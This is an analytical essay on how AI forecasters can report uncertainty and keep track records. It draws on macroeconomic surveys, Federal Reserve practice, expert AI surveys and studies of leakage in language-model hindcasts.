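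The design of the questionnaire may account for some of the overconfidence. *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) examines a change in 2014, when the Philadelphia Fed halved the width of its survey's answer ranges for inflation from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Forecasters went from using four ranges to five, on average, but would have used twice as many if they had had a fixed distribution in mind. The standard deviation implied by their answers fell by about a third. Their uncertainty about two other inflation measures, whose answer ranges stayed the same, hardly changed.

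Forecasters therefore seem to fill in a few boxes, however wide the boxes are. Some findings of overconfidence or underconfidence may be artefacts of the form. But after Knüppel and Pavlova corrected for the changes in box width, stated uncertainty was still too low at horizons of three quarters or more.

People don't always overstate their confidence. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of participants were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. In the AI Digest survey, 80% ranges were about wide enough for test scores but contained the revenue outcome only 58% of the time. For the question on public concern about AI, Epoch AI reports that the ranges contained the outcome 73% of the time.

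A forecaster with a known bias can correct for it. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, propose a method that adjusts a whole stated distribution with a single parameter, and they illustrate it on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. A simple version would multiply the width of every range by a constant, which is 1.6 if errors are normal and 80% ranges contain 58% of outcomes. However, the 58% reflects a single surprise, which is not enough evidence to widen every AI revenue forecast by a factor of 1.6.

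When forecasters have a record of past errors, the probability distributions they state may add little to it. *Surveys of Professionals* reports that the US panel's stated distributions were generally no more informative than simple ones built from the panel's past errors. A forecaster with a decent record should therefore start from its past errors. Most AI forecasters lack such a record, so they will have to rely more on stated distributions and check them as outcomes arrive.

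### Agreement is not certainty

Journalists often treat the spread of experts' best guesses as a measure of uncertainty, but experts can agree with one another while each is very unsure. When we pool several forecasters' distributions with equal weights, the variance has two parts:

variance of the pooled distribution = average variance of the individual distributions + variance of the individual mean forecasts

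The second part of the uncertainty in a pooled forecast is disagreement between forecasters. If ten forecasters all expect an AI system to score 60% on a test, each with a standard deviation of 12 points, they don't disagree and the pooled standard deviation is also 12 points. If five of them instead expect 50% and five expect 70%, the standard deviation of their expected scores is 10 points, and the pooled standard deviation rises to √(12² + 10²), or about 15.6 points.

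Members of the Federal Open Market Committee agree closely about the economy in 2028. The table compares their June 2026 projections with the ranges implied by past forecast errors. Both sets of figures come from the Federal Reserve.

| Quantity in 2028 | Lowest to highest projection | Median plus or minus past RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 1.8% to 2.6% | 0.0% to 4.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% to 4.4% | 2.3% to 6.1% |
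| Consumer price inflation | 2.0% to 2.3% | 0.6% to 3.4% |

The Federal Reserve notes that its members' projections differ from one another much less than past errors would suggest. Each member projects only the outcome they consider most likely, so members can agree on that outcome even if they all expect large errors.

Ordinary forecasters also agree too closely, at least at long horizons. Knüppel and Pavlova compared the squared errors of the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the disagreement among panelists. The table shows their figures for calendar-year GDP growth from 1983 to 2024, converted into percentage points.

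| When panelists made the forecast | RMSE | Disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the year before | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| Fourth quarter of the year before | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| Second quarter of the same year | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Fourth quarter of the same year | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Disagreement among forecasters was less than half the size of the typical error nearly two years ahead, but larger than the typical error by the end of the year, so no fixed multiplier can convert disagreement into the typical error at both horizons.

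Disagreement could still be useful if it rose with uncertainty. Giordani and Söderlind, in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, studied the US panel from 1969 to 2001 and concluded that disagreement was a better proxy for uncertainty about inflation than earlier work had suggested. Most later studies dispute this. *Surveys of Professionals* reports that some of them questioned how Giordani and Söderlind had fitted distributions to answers that used only two ranges, and that surveys in the euro area and the UK gave little support for the proxy. One likely reason is that the width of a person's stated range is largely a personal habit, while disagreement rises and falls with events.

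### How experts' uncertainty about AI divides up

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, superforecasters, and members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Participants gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each quantity. They also gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and forecasts for the economy in each case.

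The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and split the variance into the part within each person's distribution and the part between people. The table gives results for the two expert groups combined.

| Quantity | Year | Pooled standard deviation | Share within forecasters | Share between forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2030 | 1.5 points | 84% | 16% |
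| GDP growth | 2050 | 2.2 points | 73% | 27% |
| Labour force participation | 2030 | 4.0 points | 86% | 14% |
| Labour force participation | 2050 | 6.8 points | 48% | 52% |
| Unemployment rate | 2030 | 2.7 points | 85% | 15% |
| Unemployment rate | 2050 | 3.4 points | 72% | 28% |

For 2030, most of the uncertainty comes from each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast, not from disagreement between experts. A chart of only their best guesses for growth would show a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, compared with the pooled figure of 1.5. Disagreement matters more for 2050, especially about how many people will be working or looking for work. It accounted for 62% of the variance in that forecast among the AI specialists and 26% among superforecasters.

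The exact shares depend on the normal distributions, which have thin tails and may understate the chance of extreme outcomes. The analysis of growth in 2030 also leaves out 7% of the economists and 22% of the AI specialists. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result for 2030.

Even the pooled range may be too narrow. US growth had a standard deviation of 1.8 points from 1996 to 2015, and forecasts made two or three years ahead had errors of about 2.2 points. The experts' pooled figure for 2030 is smaller than either, at 1.5 points, even though AI is an additional reason for uncertainty. Part of the gap may come from how the surveys define a year's growth, but economists' record at long horizons would also lead us to expect a range that is too narrow.

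Experts' stated uncertainty also depends on who asks and when. In February 2026, LEAP asked its own panel a shorter version of the same questions. The median 50th percentile for 2030 growth was 2.7%, close to the 2.5% in the original survey, but the typical 80% range was wider, at 0.6% to 5.1% compared with 1.0% to 4.1%. The panels had different mixes of experts, but the gap between the ranges was about as large when the researchers compared only the economists.

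### Giving scenarios probabilities

Learning whether AI progress would be rapid would have removed only about 5% of the variance in the surveyed experts' forecasts for growth in 2030, and no more than that for any other quantity. Most people who write AI scenarios treat the speed of AI progress as the main uncertainty, but these experts didn't, at least for the economy.

The median expert forecast for 2030 was growth of 3.5% with rapid AI progress, 2.9% with moderate progress and 2.0% with slow progress. If these scenarios have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, the average is roughly 2.6%. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 40%, and lowering the others to 40% and 20%, increases the average only to about 3.0%. These experts may underestimate what rapid progress would do, but readers can substitute their own numbers. Someone who accepts the growth forecasts but thinks rapid progress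 is likelier can change the probabilities and recalculate.

That is useful because the probabilities varied more than the conditional forecasts. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance in the original survey and 20% in LEAP. Economists' median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were much closer, at 3.3% and 3.0%.

Forecasts need scenarios with probabilities when the possible outcomes fall into separate groups. The researchers illustrate their method with an invented forecaster who gives a 40% chance to rapid progress, with growth of 8%, and a 60% chance to slower progress, with growth of 2%. The average is 4.4%, but the forecaster's ranges within each scenario are so narrow that the chance of growth between 3.4% and 5.4% is below 1%. A headline of "4.4%, plus or minus 1" would therefore report a range that the forecaster considers very unlikely.

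Scenarios without probabilities are helpful for planning, and they avoid false precision. But readers can easily mistake a vivid scenario for a central forecast. The dates in *AI 2027* were earlier than its authors' medians, and a stated probability would have made that clear.

### An error range for AI test scores

The AI Digest survey provides enough data to try the Federal Reserve's method, which turns the RMSE of past forecasts into a range. Four of the survey's tests are scored in percent. The table repeats the errors of the median forecasts and adds the no-change rule, in two versions because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey's release, so some respondents started from the older scores.

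| Test | Median forecast's error | No-change error, scores before o3 | No-change error, scores after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −7.1 | +25.9 | +9.2 |
| Cybench | +20.0 | +47.0 | +47.0 |
| OSWorld | +12.6 | +48.1 | +48.1 |
| FrontierMath | +0.7 | +38.7 | +16.7 |
| RMSE | 12.3 | 40.9 | 35.0 |

The median forecast's RMSE is about a third of the no-change rule's, whichever starting scores we use. Following the Federal Reserve, we would report next year's forecasts with a range of plus or minus 12 points and say that the range has about a 70% chance of containing the outcome. A forecast of 60% would become 48% to 72%.

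For a forecast of 90%, the same method gives a range of 78% to 102%, but a score cannot exceed 100%. Measuring the errors in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%, avoids this problem. The RMSE is then 0.65, and the range around 90% is 82% to 95%.

The 70% figure is harder to fix. Only two of the four errors used to calculate the range are smaller than 12.3, so the range doesn't contain 70% of them. One test, Cybench, accounts for two-thirds of the squared error, and without it the RMSE would be 8.4.

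Four errors give little information about the typical size of future ones. If errors are normally distributed, independent and zero on average, we can calculate how far the true RMSE might be from the estimate. The table gives 95% ranges for the true RMSE when the estimate is 12.3 points, and the share of future outcomes that would fall within 12.3 points of the forecast for true RMSEs in those ranges.

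| Independent errors | Plausible true RMSE (points) | Actual coverage of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 to 35 | 27% to 90% |
| 10 | 9 to 22 | 43% to 85% |
| 20 | 9 to 18 | 51% to 81% |
| 50 | 10 to 15 | 58% to 77% |

Four errors are too few to rule out that the forecasts are no better than assuming no change. It would take about 20 independent errors to get a rough idea of whether a "70%" range contains close to 70% of outcomes, and about 50 to be reasonably confident that it does.

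The four errors probably aren't independent, either, because scores on these tests tend to move together. If the correlation between any two errors in the same year is ρ, then *m* tests provide as much information about the RMSE as this number of independent errors:

*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ²)

If the errors of tests in the same year have a correlation of 0.5, four tests count as 2.3 independent errors and ten count as 3.1. Even an unlimited number would count as only 4 (1 ÷ 0.5²). Collecting the equivalent of 20 independent errors would take at least five years, and 50 would take more than twelve. At a correlation of 0.8, 20 would take about thirteen years. We don't know the correlation for AI, but it may be fairly low, since the errors of 2025 had mixed signs. Even so, adding tests within a year can't fully replace adding years.

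Forecasters could collect errors faster by forecasting three months ahead instead of a year, but the resulting range would apply only to three-month forecasts. Tests also saturate, so a record lasting five years would have to combine errors from different tests. That makes sense only if the new tests are about as hard to forecast as the old ones.

Until there are enough past errors to support a probability, it would be more honest to report them without one, for example "last year's four forecasts missed by −7, +20, +13 and +1 points". Those are the errors of the median forecast of several hundred people. An individual forecaster will usually miss by more and shouldn't use the group's range.

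### When to widen a range by judgement

Past errors can't reflect a change that has only just begun, so members of the Federal Open Market Committee also say how uncertainty compares with its usual level. The Federal Reserve summarises their answers in an index, which is the number who say "higher" minus the number who say "lower", divided by the total number of members. If 12 of 18 say "higher" and one says "lower", the index is 0.61. Readers can see from this that most members think uncertainty is higher than usual, but not how much wider the forecast range should be.

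An AI forecaster could state its judgement about uncertainty as a number, such as "1.5 times as wide as past errors imply", and publish both the range based on past errors and the adjusted range. Comparing their interval scores can then show whether the judgement helped. If the outcome falls outside a range, the score multiplies the distance from the range by 6.7 for a 70% range and by 10 for an 80% range.

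| Size of the miss | Score for ±12 points | Score for ±18 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 24 | 36 |
| 20 points | 77 | 49 |

Widening the range worsens the score by 12 points in a normal year and improves it by 28 in a year with a miss as large as the one on Cybench. On these numbers, widening improves the average score if the chance of such a miss is above about 30%.

Good reasons to widen a range include a change in how testers measure the quantity, a horizon longer than any in the record, and evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A general feeling that times are uncertain is a weaker reason, because most members of the Federal Open Market Committee have felt that way in most years. Narrowing a range by judgement is harder to justify at long horizons, where economists' own ranges have been too narrow, than at horizons of a few months, where forecasters often know more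 than their past errors suggest.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

Many AI forecasts depend on what governments do. A forecast of the computing power used to train the largest models might assume that no country will limit it. If a country does, the resulting miss is weak evidence of how well the forecaster understands AI. But a forecaster who doesn't state the assumption in advance could blame any miss on policy afterwards.

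The Federal Reserve is a good model for the label because it puts the conditions on its projections next to the numbers. In the title of its projections table, it states that members made the projections "under their individual assumptions of projected appropriate monetary policy". In a note beneath the interest-rate chart, it adds that the projections are not forecasts of the most likely outcome, so the error range around them is not strictly consistent with them.

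AI forecasters should also say what kind of "if" they mean. For example, a forecaster might be unsure whether AI progress will be fast or slow, and think governments are more likely to pass a licensing law if it is fast. The table gives invented probabilities for this example.

| | Chance of this pace | Chance of a law | Chance of reaching a milestone with a law | Chance without a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
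| Fast progress | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Slow progress | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The law makes the milestone less likely whether progress is fast or slow. But because a law is more likely to pass when progress is fast, the forecaster should give the milestone a 47.5% chance if a law passes and 40% if none does. If a government decided whether to impose the law regardless of progress, the chance would be 35% with the law and 50% without it. A minister who mistook the first pair of numbers for the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law speeds up AI.

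The first pair shows what we should expect if we learn that a law has passed, and the second shows what the law would do. If the label is only "conditional on regulation", readers have to guess which pair they have. The forecaster should also publish the probability of the law, 40% here, and the overall probability of the milestone, 43%. Scorers can use the overall figure whatever the government does. They can use only one figure from the first pair, depending on whether the law passes, and they can't score the predicted effect of the law from a single outcome.

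## What should a published AI track record contain, and what could go wrong?

Forecasters can explain away almost any error if they wait until they know the outcome to state a policy assumption or to choose the wording, the deadline, the data source or the list of forecasts to count. The standard below therefore consists mostly of decisions that forecasters make beforehand. Much of it is routine in macroeconomic forecasting.

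### A reporting standard

1. Date each forecast and freeze its wording. Otherwise forecasters can reinterpret a claim to fit what happened. Corrections are fine if the original stays visible. The AI Futures Project, for example, scored both the graph it had published and the trajectory it had meant to publish.

2. Fix the resolution rule at the same time. The rule should name the source, the tester and the version of the data, and say what happens if the source disappears. When OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, it voided a question in the AI Digest survey. A rule that named a fallback, such as the judgement of an outside panel, would have saved it.

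3. Count every forecast. If 100 people each make five fifty-fifty calls, about three of them will get all five right by luck, and those three are the likeliest to mention it. Void and open forecasts belong on the list too, so that readers can check whether the voids tend to be forecasts that were going badly.

4. State the horizon. Otherwise a forecaster can improve the average by adding easy forecasts late in the year.

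5. Record a benchmark forecast on the same day. A forecaster who picks the simple rule afterwards can pick one that did badly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat simple algorithms, which nobody could have learned from the participants' scores alone.

6. Let someone else resolve the questions. The State of AI Report had predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI scientist. A system made by the company Sakana AI then wrote a paper that cleared the review threshold at a workshop, and the paper's withdrawal followed under a protocol agreed beforehand. The report counts this as a hit. Other graders might call it a partial hit, and the people who made the forecast are badly placed to decide.

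7. Keep every revision. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance in January and 90% in December, and it happens. The Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.01, and a record that kept only the latest forecast would show 0.01. Each forecast should count at its own horizon.

8. Pool the errors of many forecasters and publish them on a fixed date every year. Few individuals will ever make enough forecasts for a reliable error rate of their own. The fixed date stops organisers from publishing only after good years.

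The table shows part of the invented AI adoption forecaster's record at the end of year 5. The benchmark for adoption is the trend rule, which adds the latest yearly rise to the latest adoption figure.

| Question | Made | Forecast | Benchmark forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's result | Benchmark's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI in year 5, first official release | 12 months ahead | 32% (80% range 29–35%) | 34% | 36% | +4 | +2 |
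| Same question, revised forecast | 6 months ahead | 34% (31–37%) | 34% | 36% | +2 | +2 |
| Will any AI system pass 80% on a named test, run by a named tester? | 12 months ahead | 70% | 40% | Yes | Brier 0.09 | Brier 0.36 |
| Will a named company raise its risk rating? | 12 months ahead | 40% | 30% | Void: company dropped the rating | Not scored | Not scored |
| Share of firms using AI in year 10 | 6 years ahead | 60% (40–80%) | 54% | Open | Due in year 10 | Due in year 10 |

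A yearly summary would group such rows by quantity and horizon across all forecasters. For each group, it would give the RMSE of a typical forecaster, the median forecast and the benchmark, along with the share of ranges that contained the outcome. It should also give the number of outcomes, because forty forecasts of the same outcome count as only one test.

### How present records compare

Five public records cover much of what AI forecasters have published. The table compares each with the standard. In the revisions row, "None" means that forecasters gave one forecast per question.

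| Item | State of AI Report | *AI 2027* self-grading | LEAP | AI Digest survey | AI Forecast Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Rules fixed in advance | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every forecast counted | Yes | Yes | Not scored yet | Yes | No |
| Horizon stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Benchmark forecast | No | No | Current value only | Starting value only | No |
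| Outside resolver | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Revisions kept | None | Partly | One question so far | None | No |
| Pooled, published yearly | Yearly, one team | One team | Pooled, not scored | Yes | No |

None of the five publishes a benchmark forecast. This is the easiest omission to fix, since anyone can extend a trend from the last two years' figures.

The AI Forecast Ledger has the best documentation but the weakest rules for choosing and grading claims. It links to archived copies of its evidence, dates every change to a verdict and has two AI models check verdicts blind. But it picks the "loudest" claims and writes the grading rules afterwards. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger grades this by whether demand for radiologists fell. The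 number of radiologists in the US rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so Hinton's advice was bad, but AI could in principle have become better at reading scans without reducing demand for radiologists.

The Ledger's one hit, AI's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, comes from a bet between the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. People can reasonably bet on an event they think is unlikely if they think it is more likely than the odds imply. Without Yudkowsky's probability, the Ledger may be crediting him with a forecast he didn't make.

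The AI Futures Project put every quantitative prediction in *AI 2027* and its resolution in a public spreadsheet, and it also reviewed the text passage by passage. Vague passages were harder to grade. The project doubted that many people gave coding agents instructions through workplace chat programs, as the scenario described, but thought the "spirit" of the prediction was right. It also counted a passage about models being "frequently" updated as true, and a reader objected that nobody had defined the word. Some more precise predictions can be checked at the end of 2026, by which time the scenario has AI speeding up research on AI software 1.9-fold and the leading company reaching annualised revenue of $55 billion.

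LEAP fixes its questions and rules more carefully than the others, but a starting figure can still need revision. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The survey showed respondents a current value of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version put the value between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast implied ninefold growth from the figure respondents saw, but only about fourfold growth from the later midpoint. A record has to preserve the figure respondents saw, or later readers will misjudge how much growth respondents predicted.

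LEAP's first errors are already visible. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time and later scores may be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low.

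The AI Digest survey comes closest to the standard. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) promised, well before the outcomes were known, to resolve every forecast and publish the results. Its weak points are the sample and the measurements. Respondents came mainly through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so their errors may not be typical of other forecasters. They could also skip questions, so a different group answered each one.

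The outcome for RE-Bench, the machine-learning test, covered only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that other new models might have beaten the one tested. For an interim update, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) read a score off a graph by eye and rightly labeled it as approximate. Metaculus, an outside platform, also ran the survey's questions in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, but only about ten people forecast each one.

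### Can the missing record be rebuilt?

Most AI forecasters kept no such records before 2025, and collecting enough new errors will take years. Reconstructing old forecasts would be faster, and it works for forecasts made with simple rules. Farmer and Lafond could make thousands of hindcasts of technology costs because a formula uses only the data it is given. Researchers could reconstruct AI benchmark forecasts the same way, wherever someone archived the scores available at the time.

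Judgement is much harder to reconstruct, because nobody can reliably say today what they would have predicted in 2021. A researcher can try to reconstruct a past forecast with a language model by instructing it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether models can follow that instruction.

Eliseev and Seleznev gave three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures for a past quarter, and asked for a forecast of one of these figures a year ahead. The prompt told the model to use no knowledge of the world from after a cutoff three years before that quarter. One version gave the true date, such as 15 May 2005, and the other gave the same figures but dated them 15 February 2030. A model that followed this instruction would have only the figures and some general economics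 to work with, so its answers to the two versions should be similar. The researchers collected 100 answers to each version for 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025.

All three models failed for all three quantities. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When given the figures for November 2008 with the true date, the models mostly concluded that a recession was starting. When the same figures were dated 2030, the models put more emphasis on inflation and their forecasts were higher. Real forecasters made their worst errors in those periods, so a reconstructed record would probably overstate the models' accuracy most where forecasting was hardest.

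A failed test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome. In the 2008 case, one model often mentioned the interest rate cuts and financial stress of the preceding months, which the prompt ruled out but a real forecaster would have known about. Clear references to later events were rare in the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read. In a separate test, where the cutoff was the forecast date, a model forecasting inflation as of August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Models can also use such knowledge without mentioning it. Some answers changed when only the date changed, even among dates in the 2030s, but usually by much less than the gap between true and fake dates.

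Federal Reserve staff found a related problem when they asked another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, for past economic statistics (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025, *Total Recall?*). Its figures for GDP growth mixed the first release with later revisions, whichever one they requested. They also found suggestive evidence that it used data from later quarters when told not to. For a typical past date, it was likely to treat some major statistics as already published when they weren't. So even a model that didn't know the outcome would be unable to reproduce the data that forecasters had at the time.

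The same contamination affects claims about automated forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting published claims that these systems match superforecasters, because the claims rest on questions that had already resolved and many of the papers acknowledge leaks. According to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), a model's stated knowledge cutoff may be wrong, and later training can add newer information. ForecastBench avoids the problem by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet.

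Hindcasts of AI progress would probably be worse than hindcasts of inflation. A current model has read a great deal about ChatGPT and what followed, and telling it to forget this is unlikely to work. Researchers have trained models only on text from before a given year, but these are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. For human judgement, the only usable record is forecasts that somebody wrote down and dated at the time, and people are more likely to remember the striking ones.

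### Forecasting for an audience

The Philadelphia Fed keeps its survey panelists anonymous so that they can give their best forecasts without fearing the consequences of a miss. Public records that name AI forecasters would remove that protection, and reputation does seem to affect what forecasters publish. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. The University of Chicago Magazine quotes him as saying, "What they get paid for is their reputation." The Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey did not show this pattern, but *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods could help explain both findings.

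In theory, publicity can distort forecasts in either direction. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, but an economist's own analysis points to 6%. The analysis is noisy, so she gives it a weight of a quarter, and her honest forecast is 3%. If she publishes 3%, readers who know the weight can work out that her analysis pointed to 6%, which will look bad if growth turns out near 3%, as she expects. If she publishes 2.25% instead, they will infer that her analysis pointed to 3%. She therefore has a reason to move her forecast towards the consensus.

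*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani, 2006) shows that forecasters can't keep shading their forecasts toward the consensus once readers expect it. Forecasts become imprecise instead, because readers can trust a forecaster about the direction of her private information but not its strength. In a contest with one prize, forecasters instead exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because they gain more from being right alone than from being right in a crowd.

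*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) estimates which incentive dominates, using 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published from 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, but a weight of 0.13 would have been most accurate. An economist whose own analysis was 4 points above the common view should have published a forecast about half a point above it, but typically published one about a full point above.

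In their model, doubling the best weight cancels the whole benefit of private information. The typical error rises from about 2.05 points to 2.2, the same as forecasting average growth every year. But overconfidence would produce the same pattern, and so would honest differences in what forecasters believed to begin with. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were even more spread out than the *Business Week* ones, which is awkward for the idea that publicity causes exaggeration. (Some economists may simply send both surveys the same numbers.)

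AI forecasters can gain newspaper coverage and book sales by being right when everyone else is wrong, which gives them a reason to gamble on bold forecasts. Publishing track records could strengthen this incentive if it produces a league table with one celebrated winner. It could also weaken it, because bold forecasters now get attention without having their accuracy scored. Proper scoring rules, averaged over many questions, give forecasters less reason to gamble than a prize for first place does, and pooled errors don't single anyone out.

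In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people who cared about looking well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where uncertainty is high.

Dean Croushore of the Philadelphia Fed conceded in 1993 that nobody can hold anonymous forecasters accountable for bad forecasts, and that some economists think this makes them less careful. Surveys can publish individual records under code numbers, as the Philadelphia Fed does. But code numbers are unsuitable for company leaders who use forecasts to influence governments, because their identities are part of what makes the forecasts persuasive.

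### Forecasts that change other forecasts

A published forecast can also pull other forecasts towards it. Since January 2012, the Federal Reserve has published each committee member's interest rate projections in a chart called the dot plot. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) found that these projections had smaller errors at many horizons than private surveys, statistical models and several market-based measures, so private forecasters have good reason to rely on them. But the committee updates them only once a quarter. They can become outdated before the next release, and a forecaster who still relies on them then is presenting old information as a new forecast.

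The effect comes from publishing projections, and it would exist even if the Federal Reserve had never published its errors. But an error record could strengthen it by leading everyone to follow the forecaster with the best score. The forecasts would then agree more closely without containing more information. The committee also sets the rate it projects, an advantage that most AI forecasters lack. AI companies have a similar advantage when they forecast their own products, so outsiders have reason to give those forecasts more weight than the companies' forecasts about the labour market.

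Organisers can limit anchoring by collecting forecasts before participants see each other's. In the tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Dating every forecast helps readers notice when an influential one is old.

### Warnings that people heed

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals next year is 30% without new safeguards and 10% with them, and the government will introduce the safeguards if forecasters publish a risk of 25% or more. Publishing any number from 25% up would then lower the risk to 10%, and publishing any lower number would leave it at 30%, so no published number could be accurate.

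The useful forecast also gets the worse score. After the government acts, the 30% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a rival's ignored forecast of 10%. A forecaster who cared only about their track record would therefore learn to stop issuing warnings.

Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both numbers, 30% without safeguards and 10% with them, and scoring only the one that applies. Over many questions, governments will act on some warnings and ignore others, so both kinds of forecast will build up a record. Few forecasts need this, because a survey's prediction is unlikely to change a test score or a company's revenue much.

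### Easy questions and old errors

Scoring may also lead forecasters to favour questions that are easy to score. Five of the eleven questions in the AI Digest survey were about test scores, and the State of AI Report covers only events that can be checked within about a year. Questions about wages, democratic institutions or control over AI systems are harder to write and slower to resolve. If forecasters are ranked only on questions that resolve quickly, they could become very good at predicting test results that few people outside the field need.

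One answer is to choose the important questions first and then look for measurable outcomes. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's real-world effects. Forecasts that still can't be measured can stay on the list, labeled "cannot be scored", so that readers would at least see how many of a forecaster's predictions can't be checked.

A structural break can make an honestly reported error rate misleading, as happened to the New York Fed in 2008. An official-looking range can do more harm than an admission of ignorance if people plan around it. The summary should therefore give the period the errors come from and the largest single miss alongside the RMSE. Publishing the individual errors also lets readers drop the years they consider irrelevant. These disclosures don't predict the next break, but they make it harder to assume that errors from a quiet period will remain typical.

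### Better forecasts or better-informed readers?

The more ambitious claim for publishing errors is that forecasters who see their mistakes will make fewer of them. Some evidence supports this. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers say they found it useful to register forecasts in advance and compare them with events. In the reciprocal scoring experiment, people who competed on accuracy forecast better than people in a lottery. But the competitors were trying to win money over a few weeks, which is a stronger incentive than a yearly report.

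Publishing error rates may not make forecasts more accurate. Macroeconomic forecast errors have not clearly shrunk after decades of publication, and forecasters overestimated interest rates for about thirty years. AI forecasters may not be able to learn much from the direction of last year's errors either, since Cotra's errors ran in opposite directions in 2025 and 2026.

Error records help readers decide how far to trust a forecast, even if forecasts never improve. Suppose an official has her own estimate, with a typical error of 10 points, and then sees a forecast whose errors are unrelated to hers. When she averages the two, she should give the forecast a weight of 80% if its typical error is 5 points, but only 20% if it is 20 points.

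| What the official believes about the forecast | Its true typical error | Weight she gives it | Typical error of her combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of 5 points | 20 points | 80% | 16 points |
| Typical error of 20 points | 20 points | 20% | 9 points |

She trusts the forecast too much and ends up worse off than if she had never seen it. If she had the correct error rate, the same poor forecast would help her a little.

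The arithmetic holds only if she reads the record and uses it. Bernanke thought the public paid little attention to the Bank of England's fan charts, and private forecasters still rely on Federal Reserve projections that can go stale, despite the published error ranges. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who see the past errors of AI forecasts rely on them more sensibly. A survey organiser could easily test this by showing the error record to a random half of readers and asking everyone to make the same decision.

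The modest claim is still the better reason to publish, because it doesn't depend on forecasters improving. Even a bad record is useful, because knowing that a forecast deserves a weight of 20% helps the official as much as finding a slightly better forecaster. But forecasters with bad records have the least reason to publish them. The yearly report should therefore come from organisations that already collect many people's forecasts, such as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, and they should announce the publication date before they know the results.
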